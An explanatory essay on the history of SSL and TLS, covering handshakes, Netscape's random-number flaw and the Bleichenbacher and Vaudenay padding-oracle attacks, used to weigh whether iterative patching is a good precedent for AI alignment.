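# TLS from SSL to TLS 1.3: repeated repair under attack, and what it shows about iterating on AI alignment

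## How TLS works and what its history is asked to show

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a web browser and a website; it is the "s" in "https". The browser company Netscape built the first versions in the mid-1990s under the name Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, then took it over and renamed it TLS. Over the next two decades, researchers repeatedly broke the protocol and engineers patched it. It is now strong. In its guidance for people who run TLS, the IETF judges that version 1.3, from 2018, largely mitigates or resolves the known attacks on earlier versions. That makes TLS a tempting precedent for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. The question is whether its history supports releasing AI systems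 and fixing what goes wrong, or whether engineers could fix TLS only because none of its failures was bad enough to stop them.

On the iterate-and-patch view, developers can achieve alignment by deploying systems, observing faults and correcting them. On the first-critical-try view, some alignment failure would end the chance to correct it, so the first attempt at that stage must succeed. The disagreement is largely about whether the failures of advanced AI will be recoverable, meaning that people can still notice them, repair the system and bear the loss. Both sides could accept every fact about TLS and still disagree about AI, so a long list of successful repairs won't settle much. It matters more who noticed each fault, who could change the software, and what attackers could do in the meantime.

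TLS is also a less pure case of iterate-and-patch than it looks. Van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, divides its history into two periods. Up to TLS 1.2, the IETF's working group responded to announced attacks by issuing a patch or changing the next version, a pattern that van der Merwe and Kenneth Paterson call design-release-break-patch. For TLS 1.3, the group asked researchers to analyse the drafts before release. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi, who contributed one of those analyses in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, think the older "attack-patch-attack cycle" gave little assurance about any single version. If they are right, a good deal of TLS 1.3's strength came from the change of method. But the people who changed the method had twenty years of broken versions to learn from, and may not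 have been able to change it without them.

### What TLS protects, and from whom

TLS connects a client program, usually a browser or an app, to a server, usually a website. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current specification, lists three properties that the channel between them should have. Confidentiality means only the two ends can read the data. Integrity means nobody can alter the data on the way without detection. Authentication means the server proves its identity. The client may do the same, but on the web it rarely does, and the site instead asks for a password once the channel is up.

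These properties should hold even if the attacker has complete control of the network. Kobeissi (2025), in the university lectures *Transport Layer Security*, distinguishes passive attackers, such as an internet provider logging traffic, from active ones, such as someone running a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. An active attacker on the network path, who can read, drop, alter and insert messages, is called a man in the middle. Encryption alone does not stop this attacker, who can agree one key with the browser and another with the website, then decrypt, read and re-encrypt each message before passing it along, without either end noticing. The browser therefore needs a way to check that it shares the key with the real website and nobody else.

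TLS does not hide which addresses are communicating or roughly how much data they exchange, and it cannot stop someone who controls the network from cutting the connection. Its guarantee also depends on secure machines at both ends. Dierks and Rescorla (2008) end their security analysis in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* by noting that the client's and server's systems, keys and applications must be secure. The implementation must also be "free of security errors", which is a lot to assume of any large program.

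### The versions

SSL and TLS are one family of protocols, and people still say "SSL" when they mean TLS. Bhargavan and colleagues date the first proposal to 1994, and van der Merwe dates the first release to 1995. SSL 3.0 never became an IETF standard. The IETF did not publish it until 2011, when it released Freier, Karlton and Kocher's *The Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Protocol Version 3.0* as a historical record. In the table, "RFC" stands for Request for Comments, the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its specifications.

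| Version | Year | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | Netscape's own |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 (first draft December 1995) | Netscape's own; later RFC 6101 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | RFC 2246 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | RFC 4346 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | RFC 5246 |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | RFC 8446; revised in 2026 as RFC 9846 |

Publishing a new version of TLS does not remove the old ones. The IETF's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2021) came out in March of that year, almost thirteen years after TLS 1.2 had replaced both. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced the latest specification in July, a minor revision that keeps the version number.

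### Opening a connection in TLS 1.2

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a version, algorithms and keys, and the server proves its identity. The record protocol then uses those keys to encrypt and authenticate the data. The handshake below is the one Dierks and Rescorla specify for TLS 1.2. Earlier versions work in much the same way, and TLS 1.3 has a shorter handshake.

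The client starts by sending a ClientHello message, which contains the highest protocol version the client supports, 32 bytes of mostly random data, and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named set of algorithms. For example, `TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA`, which TLS 1.2 programs had to support by default, uses RSA to agree on a key and authenticate the server, the cipher AES with a 128-bit key in CBC mode to encrypt the data, and the hash function SHA-1 to detect changes to it. (A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint.) The server answers with a ServerHello, which contains its own 32 bytes, one suite from the client's list, and the highest version that both ends support.

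All of this travels unencrypted, because there is no key yet. A man in the middle can therefore delete every strong cipher suite from the ClientHello, hoping that the server will accept a weak one. This is a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two parties use a weaker version or algorithm than the best they share. The handshake defends against it only at the end.

Next the server sends its certificate. In public-key cryptography, an owner has a public key that anyone may know and a private key that the owner keeps secret. Other people can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the owner can read, and the owner can use the private key to sign a message so that anyone can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to, for example, a particular domain name. A certificate authority, an organisation whose own public keys are already in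 the browser or operating system, signs the certificate, either directly or through a chain of intermediate certificates. The browser has to trust these authorities, and Dierks and Rescorla warn that a dishonest one "can do tremendous damage".

A certificate is public, so sending one does not prove the server's identity. The server must also show that it holds the matching private key, which it does while the two ends agree on a secret. TLS 1.2 offers two main ways to do both.

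With RSA encryption, the client makes up a 48-byte value, the premaster secret, encrypts it with the public key from the certificate and sends it. Only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, so a single message both delivers the secret and tests the server's identity. Before encrypting, the client wraps the secret in a fixed padding format, PKCS #1 v1.5, which the server checks after decrypting. Dierks and Rescorla knew of a safer format and of attacks that exploit a server's reaction to a badly formatted message, but they kept PKCS #1 v1.5 "for maximal compatibility with earlier versions of TLS". To guard against the attacks, they required a server that fails to decrypt the message properly to carry on with a random secret, so that the attacker would see no difference, but this works only if every programmer implements it exactly right.

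Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman lets the client and server compute a shared secret without sending it. The server picks a large prime p, a base g and a secret number X, and sends p, g and g^X mod p, the remainder when g^X is divided by p. It signs these values together with the random data from both hello messages, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old signed message. The client picks its own secret number Y and sends g^Y mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(XY) mod p. For example, suppose p is 23, g is 5, X is 6 and Y is 7. The server sends 8 and the client sends 17. The server then computes 17^6 mod 23, the client computes 8^7 mod 23, and both get 12. An eavesdropper who sees 23, 5, 8 and 17 would have to work out X or Y to find the secret, which is easy with numbers this small but should be infeasible when p is hundreds of digits long.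 Many cipher suites use a version called ECDHE, which replaces remainders with elliptic curves.

The choice of method matters most if somebody later steals the server's private key. Suppose an attacker has been recording a site's traffic for years. If the site used RSA encryption, the stolen key decrypts every premaster secret in the recordings, and with them all the conversations. If the site used ephemeral Diffie-Hellman with fresh secrets each time, the stolen key can't decrypt the recordings, because it was used only for signatures and both ends have long since deleted X and Y. This property, called forward secrecy, means that stealing a long-term key does not reveal earlier sessions. Without it, the failure is not fully recoverable, because the owner can quickly replace the key but can't make the old conversations private again. TLS 1.2 left forward secrecy optional. Rescorla's specification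 of TLS 1.3 has no RSA key exchange, so every public-key exchange in that version has forward secrecy.

Whichever method they used, both ends now feed the premaster secret and the random data from the hello messages into a hash-based function to produce a 48-byte master secret, from which they derive separate keys for each direction. Each end announces that it is switching to the new keys, then sends Finished, its first encrypted message. Finished contains a value, normally 12 bytes, computed from the master secret and a hash of the handshake messages so far. If a man in the middle deleted cipher suites from the ClientHello, the client and the server have hashed different messages, so the values do not match and the connection ends.

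The Finished messages are meant to defend against downgrade attacks, but anyone who knows the master secret can forge them. The defence therefore works only if the attacker cannot work out the master secret before the handshake is over. It fails if the attacker can downgrade the two ends to cryptography weak enough to break during the handshake.

The full handshake takes two round trips between client and server before any data can flow. To save time, a client and server that have connected before can resume their earlier session with fresh random data and skip the slow steps. They can also renegotiate, which means running a new handshake inside an open connection, for instance because the server now requires the client to authenticate itself. Each variant is reasonable on its own, but they multiply the combinations a designer has to think through.

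### Protecting the data

The record protocol cuts the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes, optionally compresses them, and then protects each one against tampering and reading.

TLS uses a message authentication code (MAC) to detect tampering. The MAC is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. If an attacker changes a record from "pay Bob 10" to "pay Bob 90", the old tag no longer matches, and the attacker can't compute a new one without the key. TLS also includes a running count of records in the computation, so the receiver notices if somebody deletes, repeats or reorders them.

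Encryption in TLS comes in two older styles and a newer one. One of the older styles, the stream cipher, stretches the key into a long sequence of random-looking bits called the keystream. It combines the keystream with the message by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the letter A is 01000001 in bits. With the keystream 10110010 it becomes 11110011, and applying the same keystream again restores the A. The encryption is secure only if the keystream is unpredictable, and the keystream of RC4, the stream cipher in TLS, had slight statistical biases.

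A block cipher scrambles a block of fixed size, 16 bytes in the case of AES. Used naively, it turns equal blocks of plaintext into equal blocks of ciphertext, and patterns in the message show through. Cipher block chaining (CBC) hides the patterns by mixing each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

`C_i = E(P_i XOR C_{i-1})`

Here P_i is the i-th block of plaintext, C_i the i-th block of ciphertext, and E is encryption under the key. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender uses a starting value, the initialisation vector, as C_0. To decrypt, the receiver reverses the cipher on C_i and XORs the result with C_{i-1}.

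Attackers have exploited two consequences. First, flipping a bit in C_{i-1} flips the same bit in the decrypted P_i, so someone without the key can make controlled changes to a block, although the block before it then decrypts to garbage. Second, the starting value has to be unpredictable, but up to and including TLS 1.0, senders reused the last ciphertext block of the previous record, which anyone watching the network had just seen. From TLS 1.1 on, each record has its own fresh value.

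CBC works only on whole blocks, so the sender pads the last one. Dierks and Rescorla give an example with 8-byte blocks. A 61-byte message, a 20-byte MAC and one byte for the padding length add up to 82 bytes. The next multiple of 8 is 88, so the sender adds six bytes of padding. These six bytes and the length byte all have the value 6. The receiver decrypts the record, checks that the padding has this form and removes it.

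TLS computes the MAC first, then pads, then encrypts. This order caused years of trouble because the MAC does not cover the padding. A receiver has to decrypt a record and handle its padding before it can tell whether an attacker has tampered with it. Any observable difference in how the receiver reacts to bad padding and to a bad MAC, such as a separate error message or a slightly faster reply, gives the attacker a padding oracle. Combined with the bit-flipping trick, the oracle can let the attacker recover the plaintext piece by piece without learning the key.

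Dierks and Rescorla knew all this in 2008. Their security analysis describes the opposite order, encrypting first and computing the MAC over the ciphertext, as the most robust method, but TLS 1.2 kept the old order for its CBC suites. They required the same error message and nearly the same processing time in both cases, and acknowledged a remaining timing difference that was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". Researchers exploited that difference five years later. The history of TLS therefore includes weaknesses that its designers knew about and chose to manage, as well as some they did not foresee.

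TLS 1.2 did introduce a solution, a newer style of encryption called authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD). AEAD encrypts the data and checks for tampering in a single algorithm, and the receiver gets either the plaintext or a single error that doesn't reveal what went wrong. AES-GCM is a popular example. But AEAD was only one of many options in TLS 1.2, which also kept the older ones.

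### Three kinds of fault

Bhargavan and colleagues sort the attacks on TLS into four classes: downgrades, cryptographic weaknesses, protocol modes that interact badly, and implementation bugs. A cruder division by where the fault lies is more useful for thinking about repair, because the fault's location determines who has to act.

A fault in the protocol's design is present in every program that follows the specification correctly. Computing the MAC before adding the padding is one such fault, and most downgrade attacks and bad interactions between handshakes also result from the design. Engineers can often mitigate a design fault with a workaround, but removing it means changing the specification and then waiting for both clients and servers to upgrade. Until then, most programs keep supporting the old version so that they can connect to those that haven't upgraded.

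A fault in a cryptographic algorithm, such as the biases in RC4, is easier to fix in principle, because TLS was built to swap algorithms. Dierks and Rescorla list extensibility among the protocol's goals, partly so that a new cipher would not require a new protocol. A program can stop offering the broken cipher suite, but the program at the other end has to support a better one, and old programs may not.

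Software faults are programming errors in code that implements a sound specification. The best known is Heartbleed, a memory error. The program's maintainers can fix such an error without changing the standard or getting agreement from the other end of the connection, but everyone who uses the program then has to install the update. Bhargavan and colleagues suspect that these bugs are the hardest to avoid, and note that they appear even in widely vetted code.

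Real attacks do not always fit this division. The CBC padding problem began in the design, which required programmers to make two different computations take the same time. That was nearly impossible, and some of them got it wrong in their code. FREAK, a 2015 attack, needed both a bug in the client and a server that still accepted deliberately weak RSA keys from the 1990s. Fixing either the client or the server was enough to stop it.

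## SSL and early TLS: first breaks and padding attacks, 1994 to 2006

Netscape designed SSL so that people could shop on the web without exposing their card numbers to anyone watching the network. Netscape never released version 1.0, which someone broke within ten minutes of its presentation, according to *The Netscape SSL Break and its Implications* (1996). It released version 2.0 in 1995. Netscape gave its popular browser away, so SSL 2.0 quickly became the usual way to protect web traffic, even though its handshake had a serious flaw.

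SSL 2.0's handshake could not detect a downgrade attack, so a man in the middle could make both ends use a weak cipher suite without their noticing. The weak suite was often an export cipher, deliberately weakened to satisfy US export rules of the 1990s. Netscape's international browser used 40-bit keys for this reason, which allowed about a trillion possible keys. Goldberg and Wagner's *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* reports that several people had already tried all of them on spare computers, in as little as 30 hours.

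*Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1997) lists more flaws in SSL 2.0. In export mode, the protocol unnecessarily cut the keys for the message authentication code (MAC) to 40 bits. The MAC covered the padding but not the field that gave the padding's length. An attacker could change that field so that the receiver treated the end of the message as padding and discarded it, turning "pay Bob 1000" into "pay Bob 10".

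Netscape redesigned the protocol instead of patching these flaws, and had a first draft of SSL 3.0 by December 1995. The new handshake ended with a MAC over the earlier messages, which stopped the simple downgrade. But servers still had to accept old browsers, so an attacker could disguise a version 3.0 greeting as a version 2.0 one and then exploit the old flaws. Paul Kocher, one of the designers, found a way to detect this. When a browser that supported 3.0 fell back to 2.0, it put a fixed pattern where the padding of its RSA message would normally be random. A server that supported 3.0 refused the connection if it found the pattern, which showed that somebody had interfered. Old browsers never produced the pattern, so they could still connect. SSL 2.0 itself remained in use, and in 2016 an attack called DROWN exploited servers that still supported it.

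### Netscape's random numbers

The first famous break of SSL came from how Netscape's browser generated random numbers, not from the protocol's design. In August 1995 someone on the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptography enthusiasts, suggested examining the generator, and Ian Goldberg, a PhD student at Berkeley, took this up. *Netscape's RNG* (Goldberg, 1995), posted to the list on 29 August, described what he had seen when he ran the browser under a debugger. Netscape wouldn't release the details, so Goldberg and David Wagner, another student, worked out the algorithm by decompiling the program by hand.

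A computer follows fixed rules, so it can't produce randomness by calculation alone. It starts from an unpredictable number, the seed, and computes a long random-looking sequence from it. Anyone who guesses the seed can compute the same sequence, including the secret keys. Netscape's Unix browsers computed the seed from the time of day, the browser's process ID (a number assigned by the operating system), and the process ID of the program that had started the browser.

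None of these is very secret. An attacker with an account on the same machine could list the process IDs, and could learn the time to the nearest second by watching when the browser's network packets went out. That left only the microseconds, which have a million possible values. The browser also sent an unencrypted "challenge" number during the handshake, which came from the same generator as the key. The attacker could compute the challenge each seed would produce until one matched the challenge on the network, and then use that seed to compute the key. Goldberg and Wagner could test all million seeds in about 25 seconds on an ordinary workstation.

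An attacker without an account had to guess at most 47 unknown bits, and usually far fewer. The parent's process ID was often 1. The attacker could estimate the browser's process ID by emailing a nonexistent user on the victim's machine, because the common mail program put its own process ID in the reply, and the browser's was probably close to it. Goldberg and Wagner thought a remote attacker using these shortcuts could break the encryption within minutes. The American version's 128-bit keys gave no more protection than the export version's 40-bit keys, because the browser chose them in the same way.

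Netscape fixed this quickly. By 20 September its engineers were discussing the problem on the mailing list. Timothy May (1995), in *Re: netscape's response*, quotes Jeff Weinstein, who had taken over the company's security library and admitted that he had not thought to examine the seed code. A new browser with a better seed came out shortly after the announcement. Karlton (1996), in *Re: Mousepad RNG's?*, explained that the new browser also added fresh randomness on each pass through the loop that handles mouse and keyboard events.

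This is close to a best case for fixing things after release. The fault was in one company's software, outsiders found it, and the company could repair it without asking anyone. Even so, the new browser could not protect sessions that somebody had already recorded. The fault was also avoidable. Goldberg and Wagner cite Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, who said Netscape had declined his offer to review its security before the first release but was asking RSA to review it this time.

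### What reviewers found in SSL 3.0, and what they missed

Wagner and Bruce Schneier first published an outside review of SSL 3.0 in 1996, the year Netscape finalised the protocol. They were broadly positive but found two new attacks on the handshake.

One attack exploits the message that signals the switch to new keys. The MAC at the end of the handshake did not cover this message, so an attacker could delete it, and a receiver that didn't check for it would never turn on its protection. The attack worked only where the connection authenticated data without encrypting it, or perhaps where the encryption was weak enough to break immediately. Wagner and Schneier found that Netscape's reference code lacked this check, and a developer added it after hearing from them.

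The other, more ingenious attack exploits the server's signature in a Diffie-Hellman handshake. The server signs its prime p and base g, but in SSL 3.0 the signature did not cover the label identifying them as Diffie-Hellman parameters. A man in the middle could tell the server to use Diffie-Hellman and tell the client to expect a temporary RSA key. The client would accept the validly signed p and g as an RSA key, with p as the modulus and g as the exponent. It would then encrypt its secret k as k^g mod p and send the result.

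RSA is hard to reverse because its modulus is the product of two primes that only the owner knows. A modulus that is itself prime gives no protection. If p = 23, g = 5 and the client's secret is 10, the client sends 10^5 mod 23, which is 19. To undo the fifth power, the attacker needs a number that leaves remainder 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by p − 1, which is 22. That number is 9, since 5 × 9 = 45, and 19^9 mod 23 is 10. With the secret, the attacker can forge the Finished messages and read everything. Wagner and Schneier drew the lesson that a protocol should "authenticate what was meant, not what was said." They also noted that a cautious program might notice that the numbers had the wrong length, as Netscape's did.

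Wagner and Schneier were happier with the record protocol, where they found no active attack on confidentiality. Steven Bellovin had recently attacked IPsec, another encryption protocol, by swapping the last encrypted block of a message and watching whether the receiver accepted the result. Wagner and Schneier noted that SSL's record format was similar to the vulnerable one and that it was "admittedly conceivable" that a modified attack would work, but they didn't pursue the idea. Five years later Serge Vaudenay found such an attack, and it gave the designers of TLS more trouble than anything else in the review. It's hard to blame the miss on carelessness, because two very good cryptographers had examined the weak spot.

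### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA padding

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Laboratories showed that a server's error messages could be enough to decrypt a recorded SSL session. The attack targets the RSA handshake, in which the client encrypts the premaster secret with the server's public key. Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, starts from the padding format, PKCS #1 v1.5. Before encryption, the client builds a block with this layout:

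`00 02 | at least eight random non-zero bytes | 00 | the secret`

An SSL 3.0 server decrypted the block and checked its layout. If it found a mistake, it sent an error and closed the connection. Otherwise it continued the handshake. An attacker who sent a made-up ciphertext couldn't finish the handshake, but could tell from the server's response whether the decrypted block was correctly padded, which made the server a padding oracle.

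To see why one bit of information is so useful, think of the block as one very large number, m. If the RSA modulus n is k bytes long, a block that starts with 00 02 must lie in a narrow range. Writing B for 2^(8(k−2)), the range is

`2B ≤ m < 3B`

RSA also lets an attacker multiply an encrypted message. If c is the encryption of m and e is the public exponent, then c·s^e mod n decrypts to m·s mod n for any s. The attacker records c, chooses s, and sends c·s^e mod n to the server. The server usually rejects it, but when it accepts, the attacker learns that m·s mod n is also between 2B and 3B, which rules out most of the possible values of m.

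A toy example shows how the range shrinks. Suppose n is 10,001, the server accepts numbers from 200 to 299, and the secret m is 251. The attacker initially knows only that m is one of those hundred numbers. Multipliers from 2 to 33 can't give an acceptable result, so the attacker works up from 34, and 41 is the first multiplier that the server accepts. This means 41m is 200 to 299 more than a multiple of 10,001. Since 41m is between 8,200 and 12,259, that multiple can only be 10,001 itself. So 41m is between 10,201 and 10,300, and m is 249, 250 or 251. Larger multipliers spread the remaining candidates further apart. When the server accepts 240, only 251 fits, because 240 × 251 is 60,240, which is 234 more than 6 × 10,001.

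With real keys, the early successes are rare because only about one random block in 65,536 starts with 00 02. After those, the attacker can choose multipliers that are much more likely to work, and each success roughly halves the range. Bleichenbacher estimated that a 1024-bit key would require about 2^20 (roughly a million) queries. In tests on a simulated server with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The attack recovers the secret of one session but not the private key.

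Hal Finney tested three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher. One checked only the padding format. Another also checked the message length and version number, but sent different errors for different faults, which still allowed the attack. Only the third got everything right. The problem was partly in the specification, which did not clearly define when to send each error.

Bleichenbacher recommended changing the padding. Version 2 of PKCS #1, released that year, had a format designed to resist this kind of attack. He also suggested a stopgap for SSL, whose premaster secret begins with the protocol's version number. A server could also check that number and send the same error for a wrong version as for bad padding. A random message would then pass only about once in 2^40 tries, making the attack impractical. RSA Data Security warned the makers of SSL servers in June 1998. *RSA Material on PKCS#1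 Crack* (1998) notes that secure email was not affected, because the attack needs a server that answers automatically.

The IETF took a third approach in TLS 1.0 (January 1999). It kept the old padding and told servers to treat a badly formatted message "in a manner indistinguishable from correctly formatted RSA blocks". The server code in Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, generates 48 random bytes before decrypting and silently uses them as the premaster secret if the padding is wrong. The handshake then fails only at the Finished message, as it would for any attacker who did not know the secret.

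This had some theoretical support. In *On the Security of RSA Encryption in TLS*, Jonsson and Kaliski related the handshake's security to how hard RSA is to invert for an attacker with a limited oracle. The old format also stayed in use elsewhere. According to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, users who wanted to keep the old version of the standard got patches for it.

### Twenty-five years of returns

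The RSA padding oracle came back in 2003 through the version number. The version bytes were meant to stop an attacker from forcing the client and server back to an older protocol, as Packt's *Improvements of Bleichenbacher's attack* explains. Some servers now handled bad padding correctly but reacted differently when the padding was right and the version was wrong, which gave the attacker a new oracle. Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa (2003), in *Attacking RSA-Based Sessions in SSL/TLS*, found that two thirds of the internet servers they picked at random were vulnerable. Bleichenbacher had recommended checking the version five years earlier, on the condition that the server send the same error for a wrong version as for bad padding, but programmers implemented the check without that condition.

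Bleichenbacher's attack returned in 2014, when *Revisiting SSL/TLS Implementations*, by Meyer, Somorovsky and colleagues, described four new side channels, which are ways a program's behaviour reveals information that its messages do not. The paper turned these into three working attacks, on Java's standard TLS library and on network appliances with a particular accelerator chip. In December 2017 Hanno Böck and colleagues announced ROBOT, short for "Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat". According to the software company Paragon Initiative Enterprises, they demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key. The attack still did not reveal the key, but the server's answers let them perform an operation that should have required it.

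Even code that sent identical messages in nearly identical time could leak information. A program leaves traces in a processor's cache, the small fast memory that programs on the same machine share, and an attacker running code on that machine can measure them. *The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher's CAT* (2018) used such traces to break seven of the nine TLS implementations it tested. It also showed how to spread the queries over several servers with the same certificate, so that the attack could finish before a browser gave up waiting. In 2023 Hubert Kario of Red Hat published the Marvin attack, which used better statistics to find timing differences in libraries whose developers thought they had fixed the problem.

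So an attack from 1998 still worked in 2023, even though it had been understood all along, because the TLS 1.0 countermeasure hides a symptom of the flaw without removing the flaw. The server still decrypts unauthenticated data and checks its padding, and programmers have to conceal the result in every new program and on every new processor. Each time researchers learned to measure something new, programmers had to conceal that too.

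### Vaudenay's attack on CBC padding

Vaudenay, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, found a similar oracle in the part of TLS that protects the data. He announced it informally at a conference in August 2001 and published it the next year. As in Bleichenbacher's attack, the attacker sends altered ciphertexts and learns only whether the padding was valid, but this attack recovers the message one byte at a time and needs hundreds of queries instead of a million.

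The attack relies on the bit-flipping trick in cipher block chaining (CBC), and on the receiver having to check the padding before the MAC. Counting the length byte, one byte of TLS padding is 00, two are 01 01, and three are 02 02 02. (Bytes are written here in hexadecimal, from 00 to FF.)

Suppose the attacker wants to learn the last plaintext byte of an encrypted block, C2. The block before it in the recording, C1, ends in 3C. The plaintext byte is the letter "k", or 6B, but the attacker doesn't know that.

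1. The attacker makes up a block R and sends R followed by C2 to the server as the end of a record. The server reverses the cipher on C2, which gives a block ending in some unknown byte X, and XORs it with R.
2. The attacker tries every value for the last byte of R, from 00 upwards. Almost every time, the result is not valid padding, and the server reports a padding error.
3. When the last byte of R is 57, the server reports a bad MAC instead. The padding must have been valid, so the last byte was almost certainly 00. That means X XOR 57 = 00, so X is 57.
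4. In the original message, the server would have XORed X with the last byte of C1. The attacker computes 57 XOR 3C, which is 6B, the letter "k".

Occasionally the server accepts the padding because the block happens to end in 01 01 or a longer valid padding. The attacker can detect this by changing the second-last byte of R and trying again. To get the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of R to 56, so that the plaintext ends in 01, and varies the second-last byte until the padding is 01 01. In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, Vaudenay calculates an average of 128 tries per byte, or about a thousand for an 8-byte block.

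This worked perfectly against WTLS, a version of the protocol for mobile phones, which sent its padding errors unencrypted and usually kept the session open. TLS had some protection because it encrypted its error messages and ended the session after the first error, so the next session had a new key. Vaudenay compared this to an oracle that explodes after one wrong answer. An attacker had a 1 in 256 chance of guessing one byte, and then had to start again.

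Bodo Moeller, a developer of OpenSSL, the free library that many servers used for TLS, was not reassured. A month after the announcement, he warned the IETF's working group that an attacker who could see a server's log files might learn which error had occurred, perhaps just from how much the files had grown. OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) preserves his message and the dates of the patches that followed. In December 2001, OpenSSL began reporting bad padding as a bad MAC, so the two errors looked the same.

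Vaudenay looked for a deeper fix by considering several ways to change the encryption, but showed that they failed. Encrypting everything twice in CBC mode, for example, still let the attacker recover the message. He favored padding the message first and then authenticating the padded result, so that the receiver could check for tampering before looking at the padding.

### A proof that left out the errors

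Vaudenay spoke at the same conference as Hugo Krawczyk, the evening before Krawczyk presented a proof that SSL's encryption was safe. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, compared the three ways popular protocols combined encryption with a MAC. IPsec encrypted the message and computed the MAC over the ciphertext. SSL computed the MAC first, then encrypted the message and the MAC together. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, encrypted the message and sent a MAC of the plaintext alongside. Only IPsec's order is secure with every good cipher and MAC.

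Krawczyk showed that SSL's order can fail by building a cipher that reveals nothing to someone who only listens. Before encrypting, it turns each 0 in the message into the pair 00 and each 1 into either 01 or 10 at random. It then XORs the result with a random key of the same length. But an active attacker can flip both bits of an encrypted pair. If the original bit was 1, the pair decrypts to the other encoding of 1, so the message is unchanged and the receiver accepts it. If the original bit was 0, the pair decrypts to 11, which is not valid, and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker learns the bit from the receiver's reaction, however strong the MAC is.

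No version of SSL used such a cipher. Krawczyk proved that SSL's order was secure with the encryption it did use, CBC or a stream cipher, and concluded that implementations at the time were safe. He also called this result fragile, because harmless-looking changes to the encryption could invalidate it.

The proof was correct, but it assumed that an attacker could not tell a padding error from a MAC error. Moeller pointed this out to the working group within weeks, and Vaudenay made the same point in his paper. Krawczyk's mathematics led him to the right design advice, to encrypt first and then authenticate, years before most of the attacks that this order would have prevented. But his reassurance about existing software was wrong, because real servers revealed which error had occurred and his model did not account for this.

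### Stealing a password by timing

In 2003 Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and a fourth colleague got round both of TLS's protections in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. They told the encrypted error messages apart by how long the server took to send them. A server that found bad padding stopped at once, but if the padding was good, it went on to compute the MAC, which took longer. They increased the difference by putting random blocks in front of the forged ones until the record was as long as TLS allowed. On a local network with a firewall in the way, the server answered in 21.57 milliseconds on average after bad padding and 23.63 after a bad MAC. Individual times varied by nearly as much as the difference, so they had to repeat each measurement until they could reliably tell the two cases apart.

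Because sessions kept closing, they attacked a password that Microsoft's Outlook Express sent again in each new one. By default, the program logged in to its mail server every five minutes, once for each folder, so five folders produced 60 sessions an hour. It detected the errors but carried on. They calculated that ordering their guesses with a dictionary of 712,786 eight-letter words gave them a 50 per cent chance of success after 166 sessions, compared with 4,239 for a block of random bytes. With five folders, 166 sessions would take about half an hour if the user had set the program to check for mail every minute.

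The attacker had to be near the server and able to intercept the connection. Outlook also preferred the stream cipher RC4, so the researchers had to make the server require CBC. But they ran their attack on a version of OpenSSL that already contained the 2001 patch, which made the two errors look the same, and the timing difference was even easier to see than before.

OpenSSL (2003) released a second patch on 19 February, the day before the attack became public. The patch made servers compute a MAC even when the padding was wrong. OpenSSL thanked the four researchers for telling them about the attack, but Canvel and colleagues mention that several security companies sent them threats.

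A public argument followed over whether the protocol or its implementation was at fault. McLellan (2003) reported both sides in *Swiss Researchers Find A Hole In SSL*. Vaudenay had told the BBC that the problem was in the protocol itself, and the security writer Kurt Seifried replied that it was only in the implementation. Seifried was right in a narrow sense, since a patch to OpenSSL stopped the attack. But Canvel and colleagues had the better argument, because a protocol that gives programmers so many chances to make the same mistake is itself flawed. A year after the first warning, a leading library had tried and failed to fix the problem.

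Moeller agreed with them, at least in part. Moeller (2003), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, explained that a receiver can't know which bytes the MAC covers until it has looked at the padding. The 2003 attack distinguished a MAC over about 256 blocks of data from no MAC at all, which is a large difference. He wrote that if an attacker could count the exact number of blocks, there would be "a problem that you cannot easily work around". He suggested that TLS 1.1 should pad first and then compute the MAC. He thought encrypting before computing the MAC was generally the safest order, but in a second message that day he preferred the smaller change, because an improvement is much more useful if it gets into many products.

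### TLS 1.1 and Lucky Thirteen

The IETF kept the old order of operations and did not make even the smaller change. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006) made two main repairs to CBC. It gave each record its own fresh starting value and required servers to report bad padding as a bad MAC. OpenSSL released its first patch four months after Vaudenay's announcement, but the revised standard took nearly five years.

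TLS 1.1 also left a small timing difference that its designers kept in TLS 1.2. When the padding is wrong, the server can't tell where the message ends, so the standard's advice was to assume there was no padding and compute a MAC over everything. This takes slightly longer than processing a message with correct padding. Green (2013), in *Attack of the week*, jokes that the designers noticed this but were exhausted and wanted to think about something else.

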